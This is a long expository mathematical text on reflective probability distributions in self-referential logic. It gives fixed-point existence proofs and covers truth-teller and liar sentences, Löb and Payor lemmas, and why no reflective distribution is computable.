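The fixed point of hₘ is a weighted average of the values chosen at the two neighbouring division points. With 256 parts, it is 0.2996 × 1 + 0.7004 × 0. As the number of parts grows, both division points converge to 0.3 and the weights converge to 0.3 and 0.7. Because the graph is closed, 1 and 0 both belong to f_G(0.3). Because f_G(0.3) is convex, it also contains their weighted average, 0.3. Yudkowsky's answer to the Whitely sentence uses the same weights, 0.3 and 0.7.

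Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 1. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem*, gives the same argument in any finite dimension d. Delatte first takes K to be a simplex, which is a triangle for d = 2 and a tetrahedron for d = 3. The proof divides K into small simplices, chooses a point of Γ(v) for every corner v of the division, and extends the choice linearly over each small simplex. By Brouwer's theorem, the resulting continuous function has a fixed point, which is a weighted average of the d + 1 points chosen for the corners of the small simplex containing it.

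As the division becomes finer, the fixed points, the chosen points and the weights all converge along a subsequence. The corners converge to the same limit x as the fixed points. Because Γ has a closed graph, the limits of the chosen points belong to Γ(x). Γ(x) is convex, so it also contains their weighted average, which is x. For a compact convex set K that is not a simplex, Delatte puts a large simplex around K and moves each point outside K towards a fixed interior point until it reaches the boundary of K.

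We still need Brouwer's theorem. Delatte's notes begin with a lemma by Emanuel Sperner that implies it. The lemma concerns a triangle with corners 0, 1 and 2, divided into small triangles whose corners are each labelled 0, 1 or 2. The large triangle's corners have their own numbers as labels, and each labelled point on a side has one of the two labels at that side's ends. By the lemma, at least one small triangle has all three labels.

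To prove this, we count the edges of each small triangle that have the labels 0 and 1 at their ends, and add up the counts. A triangle with all three labels has one such edge, and every other triangle has two or none. Edges inside the large triangle belong to two small triangles, so we count them twice. We count edges on its boundary once, and those with labels 0 and 1 all lie on the side from corner 0 to corner 1. Along that side the label starts at 0 and ends at 1, so it changes an odd number of times. The total is therefore odd, so the number of triangles with all three labels is also odd and cannot be zero.

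Let h be a continuous function from the large triangle to itself. We can write every point as a weighted average of the three corners, with weights that add up to 1. We label each point v with a corner that has positive weight in v and no greater weight in h(v). Such a corner always exists, because otherwise the weights of h(v) would add up to more than 1. These labels meet Sperner's conditions. As the division becomes finer, a sequence of small triangles with all three labels converges to some point x. By continuity, none of the three weights is greater in h(x) than in x. Since both sets of weights add up to 1, they are equal, so h(x) = x.

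Glicksberg went from finitely many dimensions to infinitely many with another approximation, which he credited to Bohnenblust and Karlin. To apply it to f, fix ε > 0. Since 𝒜 is compact, we can choose finitely many distributions such that every point of 𝒜 is within ε of one of them. Let M be the set of their mixtures, which is finite-dimensional. Consider the map that sends each ℙ in M to the set of points of M within ε of f(ℙ). These sets are non-empty, since every member of f(ℙ) is within ε of one of the chosen distributions. They are also convex, and the map's graph is closed, so by Kakutani's theorem some ℙ_ε in M is within ε of f(ℙ_ε). As ε goes to 0, a subsequence of these distributions converges to some ℙ. Since the graph of f is closed, ℙ belongs to f(ℙ).

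### A second proof from the finite-dimensional theorem

We can also prove that reflective distributions exist without using the Fan-Glicksberg theorem. We first require exact reflection on finitely many sentences, where Kakutani's original theorem is enough, and then let the number of sentences grow.

A coherent distribution ℙ is reflective on φ₁, …, φₙ if it satisfies the reflection condition for these n sentences and all rational a and b. Let Kₙ be the set of points (ℙ(φ₁), …, ℙ(φₙ)) for all ℙ in 𝒜. Kₙ is the projection of 𝒜 into the n-dimensional cube, and like 𝒜 it is non-empty, convex and compact.

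For a point x = (x₁, …, xₙ) in Kₙ, consider the distributions ℚ in 𝒜 that give probability 1 to a < P('φᵢ') < b whenever i ≤ n and a < xᵢ < b. Let fₙ(x) be the set of points (ℚ(φ₁), …, ℚ(φₙ)) given by these distributions. The sentences a < P('φᵢ') < b may come later in the list than φₙ, so we define fₙ(x) using distributions over all of L′ and then keep only the first n coordinates.

The conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold for much the same reasons as before. The set fₙ(x) is non-empty because we can choose P('φ₁'), …, P('φₙ') freely, and it is convex because mixtures of suitable distributions ℚ are suitable.

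To show that fₙ has a closed graph, suppose xₖ converges to x, yₖ converges to y, and each yₖ is in fₙ(xₖ). Each yₖ comes from some distribution ℚₖ. Since 𝒜 is compact, a subsequence of the ℚₖ converges to some ℚ, whose first n coordinates are y. As in the proof for f, ℚ gives probability 1 to a < P('φᵢ') < b whenever i ≤ n and a < xᵢ < b, so y is in fₙ(x).

By Kakutani's theorem, some x is in fₙ(x). So there is a coherent ℚ such that, for every i ≤ n, ℚ(φᵢ) = xᵢ and ℚ gives probability 1 to a < P('φᵢ') < b whenever a < xᵢ < b. This ℚ is reflective on φ₁, …, φₙ.

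The case n = 2 already needs more than the intermediate value theorem. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence U with U ⇔ P('V') > 0.5, where V is the sentence P('U') < 0.5. Suppose U and V are the first two sentences on the list. T does not constrain P, so K₂ is the whole square. The table lists where f₂ sends the points of each quarter.

| ℙ(U) | ℙ(V) | ℚ(U) | ℚ(V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
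| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

f₂ sends every quarter of the square to a corner of the next quarter, so applying it repeatedly leads around the square forever. The only fixed point is the centre, where both probabilities are 0.5 and f₂ allows every point of the square.

Let Sₙ be the set of all distributions that are reflective on φ₁, …, φₙ. We have just shown that Sₙ is not empty. To see that it is also closed, we can apply the closed-graph argument for f to these n sentences, using the same sequence of distributions in both places. Each Sₙ contains Sₙ₊₁, because being reflective on more sentences is a stronger requirement.

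We pick one ℙₙ from each Sₙ. Since 𝒜 is compact, a subsequence converges to some ℙ. For any fixed m, from some point on all terms of the subsequence belong to Sₘ, which is closed, so ℙ belongs to Sₘ. Since this holds for every m, ℙ satisfies the reflection condition for every sentence of L′, which proves the theorem again.

In Glicksberg's argument, the approximate solution ℙ_ε may be slightly wrong about every sentence. Here ℙₙ meets the reflection condition exactly for the first n sentences but can be completely wrong about the rest. Correcting those errors may also require changing the earlier probabilities. Suppose the list begins with the sentence P('G') < 0.1, followed by the liar sentence G with threshold 0.3. A distribution that is reflective on the first sentence alone can give it probability 1, as long as it is also certain, for every a < 1, that P assigns that sentence a value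 above a. But every distribution that is reflective on both has ℙ(G) = 0.3, so it gives P('G') < 0.1 probability 0. We therefore cannot build a reflective distribution the way we built a random completion, by fixing the probability of one sentence after another. We may have to choose each ℙₙ afresh, and only the limit of a subsequence is reflective on the whole list.

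## What the fixed point leaves open and what it cannot believe about itself

The limit in that second proof depends on which ℙₙ we pick and which subsequence we follow, so different choices can lead to different reflective distributions. Reflective distributions can disagree about a sentence of L that T leaves undecided. They can also disagree about sentences that contain P, even when they agree on all of L.

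### Truth-teller sentences

The counterpart of the liar is the truth-teller, "this sentence is true". Its probabilistic version has a rational threshold a strictly between 0 and 1:

G ⇔ P('G') > a.

Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, observed that under reflection ℙ(G) can only be 0, a or 1. If ℙ(G) > a, reflection gives probability 1 to P('G') > a, which is G, so ℙ(G) = 1. If ℙ(G) < a, it gives probability 1 to P('G') < a, which contradicts G, so ℙ(G) = 0. Maurmann thought each value might hold for some truth-tellers, but could not narrow the possibilities further.

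All three values occur for every truth-teller. To prove this, let v be 0, a or 1, and let 𝒜ᵥ be the set of coherent distributions with ℙ(G) = v. T does not restrict P, so one completion contains G and another contains ¬G. Some mixture of the two gives G probability v, so 𝒜ᵥ is not empty. Mixing two distributions that give G the same probability leaves that probability unchanged, so 𝒜ᵥ is convex. It is also a closed subset of 𝒜, and therefore compact.

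We now send each ℙ in 𝒜ᵥ to the members of f(ℙ) that also lie in 𝒜ᵥ. These sets are convex and the graph is still closed, because we have only intersected with a closed convex set. It remains to check that they are not empty:

- If v = 1, every member of f(ℙ) gives probability 1 to P('G') > a, and so to G. All of f(ℙ) lies in 𝒜₁.
- If v = 0, every member of f(ℙ) gives probability 1 to P('G') < a, and so gives G probability 0. All of f(ℙ) lies in 𝒜₀.
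- If v = a, then, as with the liar sentence at its threshold, some completion contains R(ℙ) and G, and another contains R(ℙ) and ¬G. Weights a and 1 − a on these two give a member of f(ℙ) in 𝒜ₐ.

By the Fan-Glicksberg theorem, each 𝒜ᵥ contains a reflective distribution.

In the unit square, the truth-teller's graph runs along the bottom edge from x = 0 to x = a, rises straight to the top edge and continues along it to x = 1. It meets the diagonal at (0, 0), (a, a) and (1, 1), whereas the liar's graph meets it only once. If we apply f repeatedly, ℙ(G) goes to 0 if it starts below a or to 1 if it starts above a, and then stays there.

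We can use this to count the reflective distributions. There is a truth-teller for every rational threshold between 0 and 1. We can assign each of them probability 0 or 1 and look at the coherent distributions with those values. Every description of such a distribution gives the truth-tellers the same values, so the fixed-point argument works for all of them at once. Each infinite pattern of choices therefore has its own reflective distribution, and there are as many reflective distributions as real numbers.

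Reflection also doesn't restrict the probabilities of sentences of L. For any coherent distribution ν over the sentences of L alone, some reflective distribution agrees with ν on all of them. To prove this, we restrict f to the distributions that agree with ν, and again we only have to show that f(ℙ) has a member of this kind for each such ℙ. We start with finitely many sentences of L. Every assignment of truth values to them that has positive probability under ν holds in some model of T, and we can add values of P to that model that make any given finite part of R(ℙ) true. By compactness, some completion contains this assignment together with all of R(ℙ). We choose one such completion for each assignment and weight it by the assignment's probability under ν. This gives a member of f(ℙ) that agrees with ν on the chosen sentences. As we enlarge the finite set to cover all of L, a subsequence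 of these members converges to a member of f(ℙ) that agrees with ν on every sentence of L. If T is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, for example, a reflective distribution can give the continuum hypothesis any probability from 0 to 1.

We already know that the set of reflective distributions is not convex. A truth-teller G with threshold ½ shows that a mixture of reflective distributions can fail to be reflective even when it gives G an allowed probability. The equal mixture of a reflective distribution with ℙ(G) = 0 and one with ℙ(G) = 1 gives G probability ½. But it also gives probability ½ to P('G') < 0.1, whereas a reflective distribution with ℙ(G) = ½ gives that sentence probability 0. So ℙ(G) = ½ in a reflective distribution does not represent uncertainty about whether the right value is 0 or 1.

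### No completion has positive probability

All reflective distributions spread their probability over uncountably many completions, however they treat truth-tellers. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the draft's authors guessed that no single model could have positive probability, and a reader sketched a proof.

The proof splits sentences into smaller parts. Let ℙ be reflective, let G now be any sentence with positive probability, and let p be a rational number with 0 < p < ℙ(G). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H with

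H ⇔ (G and P('H') < p).

Then ℙ(H) = p. If ℙ(H) were below p, reflection would assign probability 1 to P('H') < p, so H would have the same probability as G, which is above p. If ℙ(H) were above p, reflection would assign probability 1 to P('H') > p, so H would have probability 0.

H implies G, so H and its negation divide G into two parts, with probabilities p and ℙ(G) − p. If we choose p between a third and two thirds of ℙ(G), each part has less than two thirds of G's probability.

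Let C be any completion. A logical truth has probability 1, and when we split it, C contains one of the two parts, so C contains a sentence with probability below ⅔. Splitting that sentence gives a sentence in C with probability below 4/9, and after n splits we have one with probability below (⅔)ⁿ. The probability of drawing C is at most the probability of every sentence in C, so it is 0.

Probability is countably additive, so every countable set of completions also has probability 0, and no finite or countable mixture of completions is reflective. This holds even if ℙ gives every sentence of L probability 0 or 1, as it does when ν is concentrated on one completion of T in L. In that case, all of the uncertainty is about P.

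### Reflectivity as a statement about P

A reflective distribution gives probability 1 to each of its reflection axioms. This does not extend to the reflection condition written as a single sentence about P, which we considered earlier as a possible axiom.

According to *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, the draft showed that a reflective distribution cannot be certain of its own reflectivity. A stronger result, later posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, shows that a reflective distribution must assign probability zero to the statement that P is both coherent and reflective.

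We can prove this with the liar sentence that has threshold 1, written here with a lower bound as well:

G ⇔ −1 < P('G') < 1.

As before, ℙ(G) = 1. Suppose that some completion contains G, the statement that P is coherent and the statement that P is reflective. Since it contains G, it contains −1 < P('G') < 1. By the reflection statement, it contains

P('−1 < P('G') < 1') = 1.

T proves that G is equivalent to −1 < P('G') < 1, and T can verify that proof. The coherence statement therefore requires P to assign both sentences the same value, so P('G') = 1, which contradicts P('G') < 1. Hence no completion contains G, the coherence statement and the reflectivity statement together. Since G has probability 1, coherence and reflectivity together have probability 0.

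The proof uses only one instance of the reflection statement, for the sentence G and the interval from −1 to 1. The probability that both this instance and the coherence of P hold is 0. Some reflective distributions give probability 1 to the coherence of P, so they must give probability 0 to the statement that P is reflective, even though they are reflective.

The sentence G also shows that a sentence can have probability 1 without being true or provable. G is false when read as a statement about ℙ, since ℙ(G) is exactly 1. It also does not follow from T and R(ℙ). Every finite part of R(ℙ) allows P('G') to be exactly 1, so some completion contains R(ℙ) and ¬G.

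The Alignment Forum result ended a plan for building stronger systems. The result's author had worked with Christiano and Fallenstein on a logic that would assign a positive probability to its own reflection principle. The plan was to condition on that principle, perhaps repeatedly, so that the system could establish more about itself. But if the principle starts with probability 0, ordinary conditioning cannot raise it.

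A less precise principle does better, at least one sentence at a time. For every φ, all rationals a and b, and every rational ε > 0, a reflective ℙ gives probability 1 to

if a < P('φ') < b, then P('a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε') > 1 − ε.

If a < P('φ') < b has probability 0, this is immediate. Otherwise, by the converse of the reflection condition, ℙ(φ) lies between a and b, inclusive. It is therefore strictly between a − ε and b + ε, so by reflection the sentence a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε has probability 1. Applying reflection to that sentence gives probability 1 to the claim that P assigns the sentence a probability greater than 1 − ε.

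We would like ℙ to assign probability 1 to the statement that this principle holds for all sentences, but assigning probability 1 to each instance does not guarantee that. In the discussion of the post, one participant recalled that Christiano had a proof that such an assignment is impossible for small ε. A reply sketched how a liar sentence might show this, but asked others to check the details. A distribution can satisfy a condition on expected values, instead of probabilities, and also assign probability 1 to that condition.

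### Infinitesimal errors

In almost every completion, P('G') is below 1 but above 1 − 1/n for every ordinary positive whole number n. In any model of such a completion, 1 − P('G') is therefore a positive infinitesimal, smaller than every such 1/n. Its reciprocal exceeds every ordinary whole number, so these completions have only non-standard models. There are countably many reflection axioms, so with probability 1 they all hold, and P('φ') differs from ℙ(φ) by at most an infinitesimal for every φ. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* suggested thinking of ℙ(φ) as the standard part of P('φ'), the ordinary real number infinitely close to it. A related proposal, *Infinitesimally False*, uses truth values infinitesimally close to 1 to avoid a paradox in a many-valued theory of truth.

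These tiny differences can matter when one infinitesimal is divided by another. A reader gave an example with a liar sentence whose threshold, and therefore probability, is 0.1. An agent can take 5 dollars or a gamble that pays 10 dollars if the liar sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The gamble's expected payoff should be 9 dollars. Suppose the agent uses P to calculate the expected payoff conditional on each choice, and ℙ gives probability 0 to the agent gambling. P can then assign infinitesimals to both "the agent gambles" and "the agent gambles and the liar sentence is true". Reflection does not restrict the ratio of the second to the first, which can exceed ½. In that case the gamble appears to be worth less than 5 dollars, so the agent takes the 5 dollars, which agrees with the probability of 0 that ℙ gave to gambling. The reader concluded that coherence and reflection do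 not determine which distribution such an agent should use.

### Why Löb's argument does not go through

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if θ is provable, then θ", then T proves θ. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) restates this in terms of belief, as the claim that anyone who trusts their own belief in a statement already believes it. The theorem shows that the truth-tellers of ordinary logic, which are sentences equivalent to their own provability, are provable. Maurmann looked for a probabilistic version that would settle the truth-tellers with P in the same way.

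No such version can exist, since all three values occur. A simpler counterexample is the contradiction 0 = 1. A reflective distribution gives probability 1 to "if P('0 = 1') > 0.5, then 0 = 1", because the condition has probability 0. If giving such a statement probability 1 forced its conclusion to have probability 1, then 0 = 1 would have probability 1. In ordinary logic, T cannot prove the corresponding statement, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to T's own consistency.

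To see where the proof fails, consider the paradox behind it, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have just derived its conclusion from its condition, so the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces truth with provability. Maurmann replaced it with probability, taking any sentence θ and a sentence K with

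K ⇔ (if P('K') > 0, then P('θ') = 1).

Suppose ℙ(K) > 0. The argument begins as it should:

1. By reflection, P('K') > 0 has probability 1.
2. Together, K and P('K') > 0 imply P('θ') = 1, so P('θ') = 1 has at least the probability of K, which is positive.
3. By the converse of the reflection condition, ℙ(θ) = 1.

We have shown that if ℙ(K) > 0, then ℙ(θ) = 1. This statement is K with ℙ in place of P. Following Löb's argument, we would next treat K as established and conclude that its probability is positive, so ℙ(θ) = 1. Since θ was arbitrary, every sentence would then have probability 1.

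But reflection does not justify that step, because it carries over only strict inequalities from ℙ to P, and K is equivalent to "P('K') ≤ 0 or P('θ') = 1". If ℙ(θ) < 1, the three steps show that ℙ(K) = 0, even though K is true when we read it as a statement about ℙ. In almost every completion, P('K') is a positive infinitesimal, so K is false there.

We could try to rewrite K so that it contains only strict inequalities when expressed with "or":

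K ⇔ (if P('K') ≥ ε, then P('θ') > 1 − δ).

Now K is equivalent to "P('K') < ε or P('θ') > 1 − δ". The argument now fails at its first step, which requires P('K') ≥ ε to have probability 1. Reflection guarantees this only if ℙ(K) is strictly above ε. If ℙ(θ) < 1 − δ, the sentence P('θ') > 1 − δ has probability 0, so K has the same probability as P('K') < ε. K then behaves as a liar sentence with threshold ε, so ℙ(K) = ε and reflection does not guarantee the first step. Maurmann found that every combination of strict and non-strict inequalities fails at one of these two places.

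Defining belief as probability above a fixed threshold c creates a second obstacle. In ordinary logic, if φ and "if φ, then ψ" are both provable, so is ψ. But as Demski (2023) points out in *probabilistic payor lemma*, if both have probability above c, it only follows that ψ has probability above 2c − 1. With c = 0.9, believing both guarantees only that ψ has probability above 0.8.

Demski proposed using a different theorem, Payor's lemma, which avoids this loss. Let B(x) stand for P('x') > c. The lemma states that if T proves "if B(if B(x), then x), then x", then T proves x. Its proof passes from belief in x to belief in "if B(x), then x". This second statement is weaker than x, so a coherent P cannot give it a lower value than x. Demski assumed rules that let T prove such facts about P, but had not shown that they can be added consistently to the 2013 logic.

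*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) tried to derive the lemma in that logic by treating "has probability 1" and "is provable" as interchangeable. Demski objected in a comment that they are not interchangeable and gave the liar sentence with threshold 1 as a counterexample.

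## Why the proof constructs nothing and no reflective distribution is computable

Yudkowsky wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the theory was nonconstructive, because the group had shown that a suitable distribution should exist but not how to compute it. Mathematicians may call a result nonconstructive because its proof depends on the axiom of choice or on theorems such as Kakutani's that have no constructive proof, because the proof shows that solutions exist without singling one out, or because no solution is computable. The existence of reflective distributions doesn't depend on the axiom of choice, but no program can compute one, because of the coherence requirement rather than the reflection requirement.

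### Doing without the axiom of choice

The axiom of choice is the assumption that every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set, even when nobody can state a rule for picking. A proof that derives compactness from the general form of Tychonoff's theorem relies on this axiom. Maurmann argued in the discussion under the post that such uses are harmless because the conclusion holds without the axiom.

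The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms without choice are enough to prove that a reflective ℙ exists if T is consistent. Gödel showed that any universe of sets satisfying these axioms contains a smaller universe in which the axiom of choice also holds. (Set theorists call its members "constructible", in a sense unrelated to computation.) The smaller universe contains T, since a program lists T's axioms. T is still consistent there, because consistency is a statement about whole numbers and both universes have the same whole numbers. The existence proof therefore works in the smaller universe and gives a ℙ that is reflective there. Checking that ℙ is reflective only requires comparing its values with one another and with rational numbers. These comparisons have the same results in both universes, so ℙ is reflective in the larger universe too.

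Logicians call this an absoluteness argument. Maurmann worked through it by hand before learning that it was essentially a case of a general theorem by Joseph Shoenfield.

We can also remove choice directly from the second proof, which requires reflection on more and more sentences. That proof repeatedly picks a point from a non-empty closed subset of the cube, such as one distribution ℙₙ from each Sₙ. We can pick the point by a rule in which we keep only the points with the least first coordinate, then among these only the points with the least second coordinate, and so on. By compactness, each minimum exists and exactly one point remains after all the steps.

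### Kakutani's theorem in constructive mathematics

In constructive mathematics, a proof that something exists must contain a method for finding it. *Kakutani's fixed point theorem in constructive mathematics* (Hendtlass, 2016) shows that Kakutani's theorem has no such proof. In Errett Bishop's version of constructive mathematics, the theorem is equivalent to the lesser limited principle of omniscience (LLPO). LLPO is the principle that in any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s with at most one 1, either all the even-numbered terms are 0 or all the odd-numbered terms are 0. This is obvious in ordinary logic, but a program that reads the terms one by one and has seen only 0s cannot safely choose either answer, because a later 1 could make that answer false.

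A simple function shows why a method for finding fixed points would give us LLPO. Let c be 0 if the sequence contains no 1. If term n is 1, let c be 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ for even n and −2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ for odd n. We can calculate c to any precision by reading finitely many terms. Now let

h(x) = c + (the point of the interval from ⅓ to ⅔ nearest to x).

If c is positive, the only fixed point of h is ⅔ + c. If c is negative, it is ⅓ + c. If c = 0, every point from ⅓ to ⅔ is a fixed point. Suppose we could compute a fixed point x to within 0.1. If the approximation is above ½, then x is above 0.4, so c is not negative and all the odd-numbered terms are 0. Otherwise x is at most 0.6, so c is not positive and all the even-numbered terms are 0.

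Each of these functions has a computable fixed point, but we lack a single method that finds it from approximations to c. In two dimensions, a computable function may have no computable fixed point. *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (2020) notes V. P. Orevkov's proof that Brouwer's theorem is false in computable mathematics, where only computable points and functions count.

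Reverse mathematics is the study of which axioms a theorem needs. Its usual base system, RCA₀, proves roughly what is true when every set is computable. Many theorems become provable if we add weak König's lemma, the statement that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. A binary tree here is a set of finite sequences of 0s and 1s that contains every initial segment of its members. In *Fixed Point Theory in Weak Second-Order Arithmetic*, Shioji and Tanaka (1988) showed that RCA₀ proves Brouwer's theorem for the interval from 0 to 1, but that for the square the theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma. They also list the compactness of the infinite-dimensional cube as equivalent to the lemma.

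Stephen Kleene constructed an infinite tree that shows why the lemma goes beyond computable mathematics. A program can decide which finite sequences belong to the tree, but none of its infinite paths is computable. *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem* (2008) relates the tree to a computable function that has no computable fixed point.

Shioji and Tanaka used Orevkov's idea to derive weak König's lemma from Brouwer's theorem. If the lemma fails, some infinite sequence of open intervals covers the interval from 0 to 1 although no finite part of the sequence does. From this cover they built, block by block, a continuous map that sends the square onto its four sides and leaves every point of the sides where it is. Following this map with a quarter turn gives a continuous map with no fixed point, which contradicts Brouwer's theorem. Any fixed point would have to lie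 on a side, where the first map changes nothing and the quarter turn moves every point. Kawai (2026), in *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma*, generalised the construction to produce, from any infinite binary tree, a continuous function on the square whose fixed points encode infinite paths through the tree.

Shioji and Tanaka also proved an infinite-dimensional version of Brouwer's theorem from weak König's lemma. Their paper covers functions but not correspondences, and the Kakutani theorem in it is a different one, about commuting affine maps. *Two kinds of fixed point theorems and reverse mathematics* (2017) analyses variants of the Kakutani theorem for correspondences.

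Approximate fixed points are easier to find. For every k, Kawai's proof uses a finite search based on Sperner's lemma to find a point that the function moves by less than 2⁻ᵏ. Hendtlass has a similar result for correspondences that satisfy a uniform continuity condition. We can't compute approximately reflective distributions this way, because these searches take place in spaces whose points we can produce, such as the square, and no program can produce a point of 𝒜. The existence proof is therefore nonconstructive from its first step, which uses a completion of T to show that 𝒜 is not empty.

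### No coherent distribution is computable

A distribution ℙ is computable if some program takes any sentence φ and any rational ε > 0 and returns a rational number within ε of ℙ(φ). If T contains Peano arithmetic, no coherent distribution is computable. The Alignment Forum post *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* gives the argument briefly.

Suppose a coherent ℙ were computable. For each sentence φ, we compute ℙ(φ) to within ¼, accept φ if the result is above ½, and reject it otherwise. We accept every theorem of T because it has probability 1, and we reject every sentence that T refutes because it has probability 0. This procedure halts on every sentence and separates the provable sentences from the refutable ones.

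No such procedure exists. Peano arithmetic can describe the steps of any program, so there is a formula Acc(x) such that T proves Acc('φ') if the procedure accepts φ, and proves ¬Acc('φ') if the procedure rejects φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence J with

J ⇔ ¬Acc('J').

If the procedure accepts J, then T proves Acc('J') and therefore refutes J, so the procedure should have rejected J. If it rejects J, then T proves ¬Acc('J') and therefore proves J, so it should have accepted J.

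This argument does not use the reflection condition, so it also works for distributions over the sentences of L alone. When ℙ takes only the values 0 and 1, the argument gives a classical result that Soare (2016), in *Peano Arithmetic and Π⁰₁-Classes*, derives from Gödel's incompleteness theorem: no completion of Peano arithmetic is computable. The argument does depend on how much arithmetic T contains. The theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which is too weak to code its own sentences, is complete and decidable, so it has a computable coherent distribution.

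A reader in the 2013 discussion asked whether ℙ could be computable if the reflection condition demanded less than complete certainty. The reply was that ℙ is uncomputable because of its unlimited ability to reason about the theorems of T, so that ability would have to be weakened. Logical induction does this by requiring coherence only in the limit.

No program can take a number n and return values for φ₁, …, φₙ that are all within ¼ of those of some coherent distribution, even if the distribution may differ for each n. With such a program, we could decide whether to accept φₙ by running it on n and looking at the last value, and this would again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. For any single n, some program does return suitable values, because it can contain them as a table.

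*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* asks whether a reflective distribution can be computably approximated from below, meaning that a program lists, for each φ, rational numbers that rise towards ℙ(φ). It suggests that this may be easy to refute. No coherent distribution has this property. Because ℙ(φ) = 1 − ℙ(¬φ), numbers that rise towards ℙ(¬φ) give us numbers that fall towards ℙ(φ). With bounds from both sides we could compute ℙ(φ).

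### From a coherent distribution to a completion

Suppose a program can consult an oracle, an outside source of answers, that returns approximations to ℙ(φ) for a coherent distribution ℙ. The program can then compute a completion of T.

We follow the random construction of a completion, but leave nothing to chance. Let Aₙ again be the conjunction of the first n sentences kept, and suppose that ℙ(Aₙ) > 0. By the splitting rule,

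ℙ(Aₙ ∧ φₙ₊₁) + ℙ(Aₙ ∧ ¬φₙ₊₁) = ℙ(Aₙ),

so at least one of the two probabilities on the left is positive. We ask for better and better approximations to both until one of them is visibly positive, for example because its approximation is 0.03 with an error of at most 0.01. We then keep the corresponding sentence, φₙ₊₁ or ¬φₙ₊₁. The wait always ends, because a positive number eventually exceeds the possible error.

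In the earlier example with sentences A and B, ℙ(A) is 0.5 and ℙ(A ∧ B) is 0.3. Approximations with an error of at most 0.1 show that both are positive, so we may keep A and then B.

We only need to recognise positive probabilities. The method would fail if it had to identify which probabilities are 0, because an approximation cannot distinguish 0 from a very small positive number. Every Aₙ has positive probability, so, as before, the sentences we keep form a completion of T.

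Conversely, a completion of T gives a coherent distribution whose only values are 0 and 1. An oracle therefore lets us compute a coherent distribution over T exactly when it lets us compute a completion of T.

### The reflective distributions form an effectively closed set

To find out how strong an oracle a reflective distribution requires, we rewrite the reflection condition. For every sentence φ of L′ and all rationals a < b,

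ℙ(φ) ≤ a, or ℙ(φ) ≥ b, or ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Each of the three alternatives holds on a closed subset of the cube, so the whole condition does too. The proof that 𝒜 is closed showed that the coherence rules are also closed conditions. A program can list all these conditions, because it can list the axioms of T and can find the logical truths and the pairs of logically equivalent sentences by searching for proofs.

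If a point of the cube is not a reflective distribution, good enough approximations to finitely many of its coordinates show that it violates one of the listed conditions. For the reflection condition, these approximations place ℙ(φ) strictly between a and b and ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) below 1. A program can therefore list basic open sets that together contain exactly the points that are not reflective distributions. The set of reflective distributions is thus effectively closed, meaning that a program can list its complement in this way. An effectively closed set of infinite binary sequences is usually called a Π⁰₁ class. *Milliken's tree theorem and its applications* (2020) describes such a class as one whose complement is effectively generated.

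A box is the set of all points of the cube whose coordinates at finitely many sentences lie in given closed intervals with rational endpoints. If a box contains no reflective distribution, the listed open sets cover it. By compactness, finitely many of them cover it, and a program can recognise a finite cover. So a search will eventually find such a cover, which proves that the box contains no reflective distribution.

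### What a search can and cannot establish

One example is the box 0.2 ≤ ℙ(G) ≤ 0.25, where G is the liar sentence with G ⇔ P('G') < 0.3. At every point of this box, ℙ(G) lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the reflection condition requires the sentence 0.1 < P('G') < 0.3 to have probability 1. T proves that this sentence implies G, so coherence requires ℙ(G) = 1, which is outside the box. The search will eventually find these conditions and the proof in T, and refute the box.

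In this way, the search can narrow ℙ(G) to any interval around 0.3. The same search can compute the probability of any sentence that has the same probability in all reflective distributions. It refutes values below and above that probability until the remaining interval is short enough.

A search cannot confirm in the same way that a box contains a reflective distribution. Let φ be a sentence of L, and consider the box with 0.9 ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ 1. This box contains a reflective distribution exactly when T does not refute φ. If T refutes φ, we can find the refutation by listing proofs. But if the first million proofs include no refutation, a later one may still refute φ.

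We can prove that some boxes contain a reflective distribution, as the existence theorem does for the whole cube. But no program can confirm every box that contains one. With such a program, we could cut the whole cube into two boxes at the middle value of one coordinate. At least one box would contain a reflective distribution, so the program would eventually confirm one of them, and we would cut that box in turn. If we returned to every coordinate infinitely often, this would compute a reflective distribution, which is impossible.

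Therefore, no box contains exactly one reflective distribution. If one did, we could compute that distribution by refuting all other values in the box. So approximate values for finitely many sentences never single out one reflective distribution. We already know from the truth-tellers that there are as many reflective distributions as real numbers. Non-computability also implies that there are uncountably many, because every non-empty countable effectively closed set has a computable member. *Effectively Closed Sets* (2012) states this for Π⁰₁ classes.

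The set of reflective distributions is closed, so we can still define a particular one by minimising one coordinate after another, as we did to avoid the axiom of choice. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* uses this rule to define what it calls the least fixed point. But the result depends on the arbitrary order in which we list the sentences. Let G be a truth-teller with threshold ½. The rule gives G probability 0 if G is first on the list, but probability 1 if ¬G is first, because it then gives ¬G probability 0.

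### Computing a reflective distribution with a halting oracle

The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it eventually stops. No program solves it, but with an oracle for it we could decide whether a box contains a reflective distribution, because a box contains one exactly when the search for a refutation never stops. We could then carry out the repeated cutting described above, each time keeping the lower half of the box if it contains a reflective distribution and the upper half otherwise. The boxes would shrink to a single point, which is a reflective distribution because the set of reflective distributions is closed.

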